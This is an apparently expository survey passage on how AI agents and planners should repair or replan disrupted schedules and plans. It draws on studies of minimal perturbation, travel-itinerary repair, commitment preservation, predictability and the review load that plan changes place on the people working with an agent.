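In Howard's example, a simulated robot crosses a grid whose map doesn't change, but its estimates of the cost of three early squares vary by about 1%. Because it replans at every clock tick, it keeps rewriting its first three steps. A robot dodging real obstacles would also replan often and change its early steps, so testers need to measure how much the new plans improve on the old ones as well. Howard uses the median improvement per replan for a closely related fault, in which a robot keeps switching plans for tiny gains.

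Unforced changes are easiest to test for in a laboratory. The tester freezes everything the agent can see, asks it to review its plan, and measures the distance between the old plan and the new one. Any distance above zero means the agent made an unforced change. Howard describes a robot that faces two equally short corridors and alternates between them, although its surroundings have not changed.

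In real use, something has nearly always changed, so the tester has to decide whether it was relevant:

1. Save what the agent knew when it made each plan, including requests, messages and the results from its tools.
2. Check whether the old plan still works with the new information. If it doesn't, the change was forced.
3. If the old plan still works, score both plans twice, once with the old information and once with the new.
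4. If the new information has not increased the new plan's advantage by more than a threshold chosen in advance, the change was unforced.

For example, an agent receives a newsletter and moves a call from 10:00 to 11:00. Nothing in the newsletter makes either time better, so the change is unforced. If the agent had instead learned that one person could no longer attend at 10:00, the same move would be forced.

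Scoring the plans with both sets of information also shows which improvements the agent could have made earlier. If 11:00 was already twenty minutes more convenient yesterday, the newsletter didn't cause the improvement. The change is still unforced, but it may be worth making, so the tester should record the gain as well as the distance.

A revision can also be unavoidable but larger than necessary. Its excess is its distance from the old plan minus the smallest distance of any workable plan. When the room closes, at least one task has to move, so plan Y, which moves five, has an excess of four. If distance is instead the number of pairs of tasks that change order, the smallest possible distance is zero, so plan Y has no excess and plan X has an excess of four.

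## Repairing a plan with the fewest changes

To judge whether a revision was larger than necessary, a tester needs to know the smallest one that would have worked. Finding it is called the minimal perturbation problem. Zivan, Grubshtein and Meisels (2011), in *Hybrid search for minimal perturbation in Dynamic CSPs*, define it by the changed problem, the old solution and a distance between solutions. If *π* is the old schedule, *D* is the distance and *F*′ is the set of all schedules that work after the change, the task is to

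minimise *D*(*π*, *π*′) over all *π*′ in *F*′

This formula does not favor schedules that finish earlier or cost less, so a deadline or budget that matters has to be one of the requirements that define *F*′. The starting schedule need not ever have worked, so a planner could also begin with a manager's wish list and look for the nearest schedule that works.

### Choosing what to keep

Zivan and colleagues measure the distance between the old plan and the new one by the number of items that change. Their example uses abstract variables, but these could stand for meetings 1, 2 and 3, held on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with no two allowed on the same day. The rules then change so that meeting 2 must come before meeting 1, and meetings 1 and 3 must fall on the same day. Meeting 1 can't stay on Monday, because there would be no earlier day for meeting 2. Moving it to Wednesday satisfies both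 new rules, so one change is enough.

Their program searches in two phases. It first picks a set of old values to keep that don't conflict with one another. It then checks whether the other items, which can move to any time, fit around them. Once it finds a complete schedule, it drops any set that can't lead to fewer changes. The first phase takes relatively little computation because it considers only one value for each item, the old one. On random problems and on meeting schedules, the program was much faster than an earlier method that handled both tasks in a single search.

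Finding even one schedule that satisfies rules of this kind is NP-complete, so the time exact methods take can grow very quickly with the number of items. According to Zivan and colleagues, finding the nearest schedule is harder still, because the program also has to rule out every nearer one.

### Moving times as little as possible

Counting changed items treats a ten-minute delay the same as a ten-hour delay. El Sakkout and Wallace developed a method that instead minimises the total shift in start and end times.

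Much of this problem is easy. A rule such as "start painting at least two hours after the plastering ends" only compares two times. Linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum under rules of this kind, can handle thousands of them quickly. The difficulty comes from shared resources. If two jobs need the same van, either one could go first, and an ordinary linear program can't express "either". The method therefore handles the two kinds of rule separately:

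1. Ignore the limits on resources and solve the linear problem for the smallest total shift.
2. Look for a time when the jobs need more of a resource than there is. If there is none, the schedule works.
3. Otherwise, take two of the clashing jobs, add a rule that one must finish before the other starts, and solve the linear problem again.
4. Return later to each of these choices and try the alternative.
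5. Abandon a line of search once its total shift is no better than that of the best working schedule found so far.

Suppose one van has three deliveries to make. Delivery A takes two hours and the others take one hour each. The goods for A then turn out to be an hour late, so A can't start before 10:00.

| Schedule | A starts | B starts | C starts | Total shift in start times | Last delivery ends |
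|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9:00 | 11:00 | 13:00 | – | 14:00 |
| Ignoring the van | 10:00 | 11:00 | 13:00 | 1 hour | 14:00 |
| Nearest that works | 10:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 2 hours | 14:00 |
| Earliest finish | 10:00 | 9:00 | 12:00 | 4 hours | 13:00 |

The solution to the linear problem moves only A, by an hour, but A and B then both need the van at 11:00. If B has to wait for A, the total shift is two hours and nothing clashes. If A has to wait for B, the linear problem gives a total shift of at least three hours, so two hours is the minimum and the program can stop without working out the details of the second case.

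A planner that looked only for the earliest finish would choose the last row. The driver would finish an hour sooner, but all three customers would get a new time, and B's customer would have to be ready two hours earlier.

El Sakkout and Wallace restrict which rules go into the linear problem so that its solutions are in whole units of time. With enough time, their search always finds the smallest shift. But each clash can double the number of cases to examine, so repairing a crowded schedule may take too long.

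### Limiting the disruption

A manager may not want the nearest schedule so much as the best one that doesn't disturb people too much. In 2004 Hall and Potts introduced a model of this for factories that receive new orders. Rener, Salassa and T'kindt (2025), in *Single machine rescheduling for new orders*, extend it. A machine has a list of old jobs in the best possible order, and new jobs arrive. The planner fits them all in so as to minimise lateness or some other cost, but may not exceed a limit, *ε*, on disruption to the old jobs. If job *j* was due to finish at *C*ⱼ and now finishes at *C*ⱼ′, the limit can apply to the largest change or to the total:

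max |*C*ⱼ′ − *C*ⱼ| ≤ *ε*  or  Σ|*C*ⱼ′ − *C*ⱼ| ≤ *ε*

These limits can lead to different schedules. In one of Rener and colleagues' examples, an eight-hour job was due to finish at hour 8 and a two-hour job at hour 10, but now neither can start until hour 10. If they keep their order, both finish ten hours late, for a total of 20. If the short job goes first, it finishes two hours late and the long one 12 hours late, which lowers the total to 14 but puts most of the delay on one customer. A planner that had to keep the total to 15 would therefore have to swap the jobs, but it couldn't if the largest change allowed were ten hours.

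Sometimes the machine should stand idle to reduce disruption. Finishing early or late counts as disruption here. Suppose jobs of six, one and one hours were due to finish at hours 6, 7 and 8. A new one-hour job goes first and the six-hour job moves to the end. The two short jobs then each finish five hours early and the long one finishes three hours late, a total of 13 hours. If the machine waits for an hour after the new job, all three finish four hours from their original times, and the total falls to 12.

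The kind of limit also affects how hard the problem is to solve. For two common goals, minimising the worst lateness and minimising the sum of finishing times, fast exact methods exist if the limit applies to the largest change. Both problems become NP-hard if the limit applies to the total change or if each job has its own limit. At least for these goals, a scheduler for one machine can therefore quickly find the best schedule in which no job moves by more than an hour, but it may struggle if every customer negotiates a different limit.

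Bean and colleagues took another approach, match-up scheduling, which limits how long the disruption lasts. After a breakdown, the planner chooses a future time, rearranges the work before it, and follows the old schedule after it. Tewari notes in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) that Bean and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, rejoining the old schedule is the best response.

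In the simplest case, the planner can rejoin the schedule once spare time in the schedule has absorbed the delay. If a machine breaks down for three hours on Monday morning and has an hour free every afternoon, it can catch up by Wednesday evening. Anyone whose work falls on Thursday or later doesn't need to know about the breakdown. If the machine had no free time, the delay would persist unless the factory found overtime or another machine. The spare hours that Leus and Herroelen added to absorb overruns would also let a planner rejoin the schedule sooner.

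Rejoining the original plan early can mean more disruption beforehand, because the planner has to compress or swap jobs to catch up. Rejoining later allows smaller changes but affects more people.

### Why changing a plan can be as hard as making one

All these methods start from a fixed list of jobs. Repairing a plan made of actions may also require new steps, such as renting a car because the train isn't running. In 1995 Nebel and Koehler proved that, in the worst case, having an old plan doesn't make it easier to find a new one. Saetti and Scala note that reusing a plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in the same class of very hard problems as general planning.

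Repairing a plan can be as hard as planning from scratch, because the old plan may be useless. If a method could always repair plans quickly, it could also solve any planning problem quickly by starting from an unrelated plan, such as one for opening a door. Nebel and Koehler proved that repair can be strictly harder than planning from scratch when it must also keep as much of the old plan as possible.

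Most repairs are far from this worst case. When an airline cancels one flight, the traveller's hotel and meetings usually still exist. How far the damage spreads depends on which steps rely on which. Tewari calculates how many steps an agent should expect to recheck when one step, chosen at random, fails:

1 + *R*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through other steps. If six steps form a single chain, all 15 pairs are dependent and the agent should expect to recheck 3.5 steps. If they form three separate chains of two, only three pairs are dependent and the agent should expect to recheck 1.5. These are upper estimates of how many steps a failure affects, because a substitute that achieves the same result as the failed step leaves the later steps intact.

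### How much of the plan survives

Fox and colleagues tested whether repair helps in practice by comparing it with planning again from scratch. They used LPG, a program that finds plans by local search, making small changes to a flawed draft until it works. For repair, they gave LPG the old plan as the draft to adapt to the new situation. The repaired plans stayed closer to the originals, and LPG could also produce them faster.

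Tewari quotes figures for DriverLog-Time, a test problem in which drivers and lorries deliver packages. Repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%. These actions are due to start immediately, so a driver may already be walking to the lorry when the plan changes. The figures come from only one kind of problem, but Fox and colleagues also found that repair had a greater advantage on larger problems. This makes sense because a small fault affects a smaller share of a large plan, while a planner that starts again has to rebuild all of it.

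Local search stays near the old plan but may miss an even nearer one. Saetti and Scala found a way to guarantee the nearest plan using ordinary planning software. They rewrite the problem so that the cost of a plan equals its distance from the old one:

- Reusing a step from the old plan costs nothing.
- A step that was not in the old plan costs 1, and so does repeating an old step more times than before.
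- Once the new plan is complete, the program must account for every old step it didn't use, at a cost of 1 each.

Suppose the old plan has six steps. A new plan that keeps five of them and adds three is at distance 4 from the old one, counting one dropped step and three new ones. A plan of four entirely new steps is at distance 10, because it drops all six old steps and adds four. Any program that minimizes distance will return the eight-step plan, although it is twice as long as the other. The guarantee therefore covers only the distance, and whether such a long repair is worthwhile depends on how much trouble the larger change would cause other people.

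Saetti and Scala tested their software on problems from a 2018 planning competition. They applied one, two or five random actions to each starting situation and allowed half an hour per problem. With A\*, a standard search method, one version found the plan nearest the old one for 234 of 318 problems. When it ignored the old plan and looked for the lowest-cost plan, it solved 125. The search for the nearest plan first tries steps that don't count as changes, so it quickly reuses whatever still works in the old plan. This is consistent with Nebel and Koehler's theorem, which concerns the worst case, because most of these changes were small. The problems got harder with more random actions, and the software solved 85 of 106 after one action and 72 after five.

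The results also depended on the planner. Delfi1, which won the competition, solved 229 of the rewritten problems and 243 of the originals, probably because it spent too long preparing the larger input. On the Termes problems, its repaired plans differed from the old ones by an average of 0.65 steps, compared with 29 when it planned from scratch. The guarantee holds only if the planner searches until it finds an optimal plan. Another planner, Lama, normally keeps looking for better plans after it finds one, but the researchers stopped it after its first round of search. Its repaired Termes plans differed from the old ones by an average of 1,160 steps, compared with 605 when it planned from scratch.

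The plan closest to the original by this measure may still not be the least disruptive for other people. Babli and colleagues simulated agents that had separate goals but shared resources, so one agent's repair could break another's plan and force it to make repairs too. Repairs that kept the original bookings caused fewer of these further repairs than those that kept the original actions. When some disruption was unavoidable, keeping the bookings could also reduce the time other agents lost.

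### Repairing one branch at a time

Hierarchical planners record why each step is in the plan. They start with a broad task and divide it into smaller ones until they reach actions that someone can carry out. For example, "attend the conference" might become "get there" and "find somewhere to stay", and "get there" might become "book a flight" and "book a taxi from the airport". The result is a tree with the actions at the ends of its branches.

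When an action fails, the planner can replace the smallest branch that contains it. If an airline cancels the flight, the planner first looks for another way to complete "get there", perhaps a later flight or a train. The hotel is on a different branch, so it stays the same. If every way of getting there fails, or the replacement makes a later step impossible, the planner moves up the tree and tries again with a larger branch, up to the whole trip. One such program, IPyHOPPER, simulates the rest of the plan to find the action that will fail and works upwards from there.

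This method keeps changes local, but it doesn't guarantee the fewest changes. A planner might replace a whole branch when changing one step would have been enough, or miss a smaller repair on another branch. It can also take a long time if it has to examine many combinations. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* attributes differences in speed and success partly to how programs backtrack when they reach a dead end. Some undo one decision at a time, starting with the latest, while others jump back past several.

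An agent would also need to build the tree, because a written to-do list doesn't record which steps belong together. The agent could keep that information when it makes the plan or work it out afterwards.

### Seven hundred disrupted trips

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repair with full replanning for software travel agents. Each test began with a traveller's request and an itinerary that met it. The researchers then made one or more flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. In 500 cases they removed one item. In 125 of these, the traveller had insisted on the hotel that was removed, so the correct answer was that no itinerary would work. In another 200 cases they removed two or three items, and a solution always existed.

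They tested three methods:

- **Full replanning** used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements, and then a program called Z3 to find an itinerary that satisfied them. It made no attempt to keep the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair** used IPyHOPPER, without a language model.
- **Local editing** asked a language model to add, replace or delete individual items, and gave it a limited number of rounds to correct its work.

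Each method that needed a language model had three versions, one each using Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. The table shows the most successful version of each method. An edit is a change to something the traveller would notice, such as a flight on one route, a hotel in one city or an attraction on one day.

| | Full replanning (Gemini) | Hierarchical repair | Local editing (DeepSeek) |
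|---|---|---|---|
| **One item removed** | | | |
| Correct outcomes | 97.0% | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Average edits | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Itinerary kept | 65% | 93% | 92% |
| **Two or three items removed** | | | |
| Correct outcomes | 93.0% | 89.0% | 75.5% |
| Average edits | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Itinerary kept | 57% | 87% | 87% |

With one item missing, full replanning and hierarchical repair were about equally reliable, differing by 0.2 points, or one case in 500. But full replanning changed more than six times as much of the plan. A traveller who lost one museum visit might also have received a new hotel and different flights.

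The number of edits and the share of the itinerary kept are measured only on successful repairs, so a method could look stable by failing on the trips that needed large changes. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared full replanning and hierarchical repair on the trips where both succeeded. Full replanning still made more edits, with 6.8 against 1.0 for single disruptions and 9.1 against 2.2 for the others.

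Hierarchical repair made about as few edits as possible, although the method doesn't guarantee this. Of the 178 harder trips it repaired, 137 had lost two items and 41 had lost three, an average of 2.23 per trip. Each lost item had to be removed from the plan, so the minimum was one edit per item, and hierarchical repair also averaged 2.23 edits per trip.

Hierarchical repair failed on 22 harder trips. On 12 of them it ran out of time after five minutes, although it usually needed about two seconds. Both methods succeeded on 167 trips, and full replanning solved 19 of the 22 that hierarchical repair couldn't. An agent that tried hierarchical repair first and replanned only if that failed would have fixed 197 of the 200 trips (98.5%), with an average of about 2.8 edits. The researchers didn't test this combination, and the traveller would sometimes have waited five minutes before replanning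 began, though a shorter time limit would reduce that wait.

Local editing was less dependable when several things went wrong. With Gemini, it repaired 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction. These groups used different itineraries, so the third loss may not explain the whole drop. Local editing also used more tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) than full replanning. For single disruptions, it used around 20,000 per trip, while full replanning used about 1,000.

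An agent also has to recognise when no repair is possible. With DeepSeek, full replanning refused only 85 of the 125 impossible requests, while local editing refused all of them. Local editing therefore scored better overall with that model, although it fixed fewer of the trips that could be repaired.

These results don't show that planning from scratch must cause so much change. The researchers never told the replanner to preserve any of the original plan, so nothing in its instructions favoured the traveller's existing hotel over another that fitted the budget. The methods also differed in which alternatives they considered, what feedback they received and how long they could run, so it's hard to attribute the difference in results to the hierarchy alone. The disruptions were synthetic and arrived together before the trip began, whereas a real traveller may learn of a cancelled flight on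 Monday and a full hotel on Wednesday, after spending some of the money.

### Starting again from the old plan

A replanner can keep more of the old plan by starting from that plan. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) tests this in another trip-planning system. When an attraction closed, replanning from the previous solution kept 81% of the itinerary, compared with 35% for planning from scratch. The researchers also looked for the most stable plan whose quality was close to the best available. In that comparison, the most stable plan kept 69.7% of the old one, replanning from the previous solution kept 68.0% and planning from scratch kept 66.8%. Their system rarely had a more stable plan without a larger loss of quality, so the benefit of repair depends on whether there are good plans similar to the old one.

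Language models add a risk that the older programs avoid, because they may alter parts of the plan that need no repair. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) tested how well two kinds of language model repaired plans that had failed after the agent completed at least one step. A repair passed if the software could read the new plan and every completed step was unchanged. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 40% of repairs by one model and 38% by the other passed. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the figures were 55% and 74%. Some failures may have been harmless rewording or formatting errors, and the agents started again from the beginning after each repair, so the changes didn't corrupt work in progress. In real use, an agent that rewrites a completed step could repeat it, for example by booking the same hotel twice.

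Yuan and colleagues' local editor avoided this problem by having the model name the items to change and leaving everything else as it was. In AgentScope, the agent replaces its whole to-do list at every update, so nothing protects the items that should stay the same. Developers could protect them by asking the model for a list of edits and having ordinary software copy the rest of the plan.

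## Predictability is not the same as stability

Predictability is how well a person can foresee what an agent will do, whether or not its plan changes. It depends on what that person knows, so nobody can calculate it from the old and new plans alone. Ordinary software can keep a new plan close to the old one by copying the unaffected steps, but people may still be surprised if they never saw the old plan or didn't hear about the steps that changed.

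### Why people who work together need to predict each other

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, describe what people need from one another when they coordinate their work, and where automated systems fall short. They list four requirements:

- Everyone involved agrees, often without saying so, to work together and to put some of their own short-term goals aside.
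- They can predict each other's actions reasonably well.
- They can redirect each other when conditions or priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

People can plan their own work only if they can predict the work it depends on. Skilled teams learn to predict each other's work through long experience together, while organisations with high staff turnover use set procedures. An agent that has just joined a team has no shared history, so its colleagues will probably need explicit rules about what it does and when.

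According to *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), people need to predict what someone will do, how long a task will take and how difficult it will be. Shared routines also let people learn from what doesn't happen. If a supplier always phones about late deliveries, no call by noon means the lorry is on its way. If the supplier phones about only some late deliveries, the customer can't conclude that from the lack of a call.

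Common ground has to be maintained continually. *Ten Challenges* describes an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether a staff member had noticed it, so he called to check. Similarly, an agent that updates a shared plan can't tell from the update alone who has read it.

People can also warn each other that the usual predictions no longer hold. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency lights so that other drivers don't expect the car to follow the normal rules. According to Klein and colleagues, anyone who drops out of joint work has a similar duty to tell the others.

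Making agents more adaptable can make them harder to predict. Airline pilots sometimes can't tell what their flight management system is doing, why, or what it will do next. *Ten Challenges* also warns that operators may become reluctant to adjust to a system that keeps adjusting to them. The article relies on earlier research and observation, with no experiment of its own, so it doesn't establish how much predictability people need.

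### Comparing a plan with what people expected

The plan distances used to measure stability can also help define predictability. Let *π* be the old plan, *π*′ the new one, and *E* the plan that a particular person would have guessed just before seeing *π*′.

- The new plan is stable if *D*(*π*, *π*′) is small.
- It is predictable to that person if *D*(*E*, *π*′) is small.

Someone who has heard no news will usually guess that the old plan still holds. In that case *E* and *π* are the same, and so are the two distances, so stability often works as a substitute for predictability. It stops working when people know less than the old plan contains, or when they know something that lets them foresee the change.

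A plan that never changes is stable, but colleagues who haven't seen it can only guess what the agent will do. A plan that an agent rewrites and publishes every Monday may be very unstable, but anyone who reads it knows what the agent will do that week. They also know when the next revision is due, so they can put off some decisions until then. They don't know what the revision will contain, though, so the regular schedule is little help to a supplier who needs two weeks' notice.

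In the example of the six tasks and the closed room, plan X moves one task to the end of the day and plan Y pushes five tasks back. If the office's rule is that a displaced task goes last, anyone who hears about the closure can work out plan X without seeing it. If the rule is that tasks keep their order, they will expect plan Y. The same revision can therefore be predictable in one office and surprising in another, even though its distance from the old plan is the same in both.

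Dragan and colleagues (2013) distinguish predictable robot movement, which matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, from legible movement, which lets an observer quickly work out the goal. Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the left. Someone who knew the goal would probably predict a straight reach, but for much of the way the robot's hand could be heading for either cup. A reach that swings out to the left is less predictable but reveals the goal sooner.

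Behaviour is explicable if it matches what the observer expects of the agent, and often several actions would. A courier with two equally good routes can take either without puzzling anyone, but a customer can't predict when the van will arrive. An approver may easily accept an explicable revision because it looks sensible. That doesn't help a nurse who has to find childcare for a new shift, unless the nurse could foresee which of the sensible options the agent would choose.

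### Protecting promises instead of steps

Cushing and Kambhampati (2005) held that an agent that replans should respect the commitments its old plan created, but may change everything else. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, builds on this view. It traces the aim of preserving the old plan to STRIPS, a robot planning system from the early 1970s. When something went wrong, STRIPS looked for actions that would bring the robot back to a point where it could resume its original plan. Later research on single agents mostly still tried to disturb the plan as little as possible. The paper argues that this is the wrong aim when several agents share a world, because the others depend on only some of what each agent does.

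In one of their examples, two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, are exploring a planet, and Spirit relies on Opportunity to send its experimental results back to base. Opportunity can rearrange the rest of its day as long as it still collects and transmits Spirit's data.

In another example, someone is flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, where they have agreed to meet a friend at 15:00. The airline cancels the first flight. The traveller could take a later flight that lands at 17:00 and still catch the original connection. This replaces one step, for a distance of 2, but the traveller misses the meeting. Renting a car for the whole journey replaces both flights, for a distance of 4, but gets the traveller to Las Vegas in time. A planner that minimised the number of changed steps would choose the later flight.

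To protect commitments instead, with a penalty *p*ₖ for breaking each one, the planner should

minimise Σ *p*ₖ*b*ₖ

Here *b*ₖ is 1 if the new plan breaks commitment *k* and 0 otherwise. Penalties work better than absolute rules because the event that upset the old plan may have made some commitments impossible to keep. The same formula can preserve steps if every step of the old plan is listed as a commitment, so the two approaches differ only in what they list.

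Talamadupula and colleagues tested both in their simulated warehouse, on 48 problems with one to 12 packages to deliver. Packages fell off their carriers at random, and forklifts and transporters broke down. One version of the planner tried to keep the old steps, another tried to keep commitments, and a third ignored the old plan. The version that kept the old steps generally broke the most commitments. The version that ignored the old plan was orders of magnitude faster than the others.

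The experiment is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers defined commitments without considering whether anyone relied on them. They simulated the old plan and recorded a commitment each time a forklift held a package, a package sat on a transporter, a truck towed a broken carrier or a package reached a packager. Every commitment carried the same penalty, and the planner checked only that the event happened, however late. The results show that preserving an agent's steps is a poor way to preserve the results of those steps, but not that an agent can identify and protect the people who depend on it.

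Similarity between the old and new plans also helps people who have to check the changes. Talamadupula and colleagues accept that it reduces the work of mission controllers on Earth, who have to check changes to a rover's plan.

### When the agent doesn't know who relies on it

The warehouse planner received a complete list of commitments, which an office agent rarely has. If an office agent may change everything except the commitments it knows about, it could do a lot of damage without breaking any of them.

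Preserving steps is reasonable when an agent doesn't know which ones people rely on. Suppose the probability that someone relies on a step is *q* for every step. A revision that drops *k* steps will then break *kq* commitments on average, so to protect commitments, the agent should drop as few steps as possible.

Most agents know a little more than that. Suppose an agent has promised one step to a client and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone relies on each of the others. If all promises matter equally, dropping the client's step breaks one promise, while dropping four other steps breaks 0.8 promises on average and dropping six breaks 1.2. The agent should therefore be willing to drop four other steps to protect the client's, but not six.

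The probabilities could also vary between steps, and would be close to 0 for a step that nobody else knows about. The argument from ignorance therefore supports a weighted count of changed steps, with most of the weight on steps that other people can see or that involve them.

An agent can keep its plan stable and still fail someone if it doesn't know that person is relying on it. Klein and colleagues discuss a driver, Bob, who doesn't know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. If Alice knows he is there, she can drive more slowly and avoid short cuts that are hard to follow. If she doesn't know, she might keep to her planned route and still lose him in traffic, because he was relying on her speed, which may not have been part of her plan.

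Arranging the convoy through a third person can also go wrong. Bob may be unsure whether Alice agreed to it, so when she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and stop following. If they had spoken directly, each would know what the other expected. An agent could similarly ask the people involved in a step whether they are counting on it. But asking about every step would take their time, so the agent would still need to guess which ones are worth asking about.

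### Telling people what will change

An agent could also change its plan freely and tell everyone about each change. A message that people read and understand makes their expectations match the new plan, so *D*(*E*, *π*′) falls to zero. The message doesn't affect *D*(*π*, *π*′) or the work that people have to redo. A nurse who knows when the new shift starts still has to find childcare. Telling people can therefore replace stability only when a change causes trouble mainly by surprising them, or when they hear about it early enough that they haven't yet acted on the old plan.

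*Ten Challenges* describes the time spent sending signals and monitoring others as a burden of working together, and says everyone should help limit it. It also notes that automatic alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too late, or too early and therefore too often.

*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent should send messages to the person it works with. Twelve people each worked with an agent in a simulated home on chores such as setting a table or putting away groceries. The person and the agent each saw only part of the home, so neither knew where everything was or what the other was doing. Each participant tried three versions of the agent. One never sent messages, one sent a message before every physical action, and one chose when to send them.

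The selective agent treated a message as one more action it could take. It made assumptions about what it couldn't see, such as "Bob may know where the cupcake is", and used a language model to score the action that suited each set of assumptions:

*U* = *L* × *G* − *C*

*L* is how likely the assumptions are to be true, *G* is how much the action would help if they are, and *C* is the action's cost, based on the distance to walk or the length of the message. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Bob knows where the cupcake is, his answer would be worth 0.7, and asking him has a cost of 0.1. Then the message scores 0.32. If searching the living room scores 0.2, the agent should ask Bob.

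| Agent's messages | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Selective | 72.42 |
| None | 75.67 |
| Before every action | 114.25 |

The work took 58% more steps with constant messages than with selective ones. The experiment's design made some increase likely, because each message used time the agent could have spent on physical work. The silent agent took only 4% more steps than the selective one, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 12 people. In tests with pairs of AI agents and no people, stopping all messages also raised the average only slightly, from 42.76 steps to 45.38.

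The participants' opinions differed more clearly. They rated each agent from 1 to 7 on four questions. The selective agent scored significantly higher than the silent one for trust and for acting in line with their intentions, and significantly higher than the constant one for usefulness and efficiency. In interviews, people said they couldn't tell what the silent agent was doing and that the constant one kept interrupting them. Silence therefore added little time but seems to have reduced trust. The study can't show whether people would accept more changes if the messages were better, because it compared amounts of communication and every version of the agent could change its plans.

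Mozannar and colleagues studied 12 people who each used Magentic-UI for about an hour, running three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. Three participants wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. Three, including one of the same people, found it excessive that the system asked them to approve changes they had requested. They learned little from the request because they already expected the change. But three participants, including one who had complained about the extra approval, found that the system hadn't included their changes. A short note showing what had changed might have addressed both complaints. These remarks come from interviews with a few people, so the counts don't indicate how common such views are.

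### Letting people watch the work

People can also learn what an agent is about to do by watching it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, built an agent that designs web pages in Figma, a program in which several people can edit the same design. The user could watch it draw each element, and a small character on the screen showed where it was working. All ten professional designers in the first study could anticipate its next steps, so the drawing was legible in the sense used for robots. One designer saw the style it was using for the top of a page and began collecting reference images for the next section. Another said that seeing the agent draw a button was easier than reading a paragraph about it.

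The agent could not tell its own changes from the designers', so it sometimes misread their edits or undid them. Designers who experienced this stopped editing while the agent worked. Although they could see every step it took, they had not been able to predict how it would respond to their own actions.

The researchers then built a second version, CLEO, which tracked the user's edits separately and changed its plan only when an edit conflicted with the plan or suggested a new direction. Twelve designers used it for 255 requests. They watched the agent during 70% of the requests and worked alongside it during 34%. Two timed their own work to finish when the agent did. Neither study included a version that hid its steps, so the evidence that watching improved prediction comes from the designers' own accounts and memories of other tools. Watching also suits a shared canvas better than a task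 that runs overnight.

### Letting people choose what can change

An agent is easier to predict if a person can limit a revision to certain steps. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AMBIPOM, which shows a plan as a diagram of connected steps. Users can edit the diagram themselves or ask a language model to rewrite either the whole plan or only the steps they select. Thirteen people from one research laboratory, all frequent users of language models, each corrected faulty plans for eight questions. They considered rewriting the whole plan easy but risky, like "rolling a dice".

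The researchers also ran an automated test with 1,150 faulty plans and instructions for fixing them. When the model rewrote a whole plan, it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average for every type of correction, so by that measure its revisions were very stable. The participants' unease may have come from not knowing which steps would change, or whether the change would break something. The comparison is only suggestive, because the automated instructions identified the exact steps to fix, and people often write vaguer ones.

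Limiting the rewrite to selected steps guaranteed that the others stayed the same, but often made the plan worse. For the maths problems, the researchers ran the corrected plans and checked the final answers:

| Correction needed | Rewrite the whole plan | Rewrite selected steps | Rewrite selected steps with the whole plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Change a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
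| Assign a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| Average | 84% | 55% | 66% |

Limiting the revision to the selected steps did little harm when the correction affected only those steps, as with a new description. It worked poorly when the correction also required new connections to the rest of the plan. Letting the model see the whole plan helped, so part of the problem was missing information, but the model still couldn't change the connections between the selected steps and the others. A person who limits a revision knows where the changes will be, but may get a plan that no longer works.

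People also have to check the result. Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect a plan thoroughly before running it. Over their sessions, they came to trust the model's help with merging and splitting steps, but they also grew tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them. An agent that reports every change accurately may therefore still surprise people late in a session, because they have stopped reading its reports.

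## How much change people can absorb

Review load and notice limit how much change people can follow. Review load is the share of a person's time spent examining proposed changes. People sometimes stop reading an agent's reports because they have no time left for them. Notice is the time between learning of a change and having to act on it.

People can read only so many updates in a day, and they need time to act on a change. An agent can stay within one of these limits and exceed the other. Thirty updates a day about next month's meetings give people plenty of notice but may take much of the day to read. A message at 8:55 saying that a 10:00 meeting now starts at 9:00 is quick to read but comes too late for anyone still on the train.

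### Working out the review load

Suppose a person receives *r* prompts per minute and spends *t* minutes reviewing each one. The review load is

*L* = *r* × *t*

If a review takes 10 seconds and a prompt arrives every 30 seconds, the load is 10/30, or 33%. The table shows the load for three intervals that researchers have tested. The last column adds 5 seconds after each review for people to find their place in the work they left. The 10-second and 5-second figures are made up for illustration.

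| Time between prompts | Prompts in 15 minutes | Load with 10-second reviews | Load including 5 seconds to resume work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 | 33% | 50% |
| 45 seconds | 20 | 22% | 33% |
| 120 seconds | 7 or 8 | 8% | 13% |

The load on a person adds up across agents. If ten agents each ask one question an hour and each question takes three minutes to answer, they use half of the person's time, although each agent alone uses only 5%.

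The formula also gives a minimum interval of *t*/*M* between prompts, where *M* is the largest share of their time a person can spare. Someone who can spare 10% should get a 10-second review no more than once every 100 seconds, and a five-minute review no more than once every 50 minutes.

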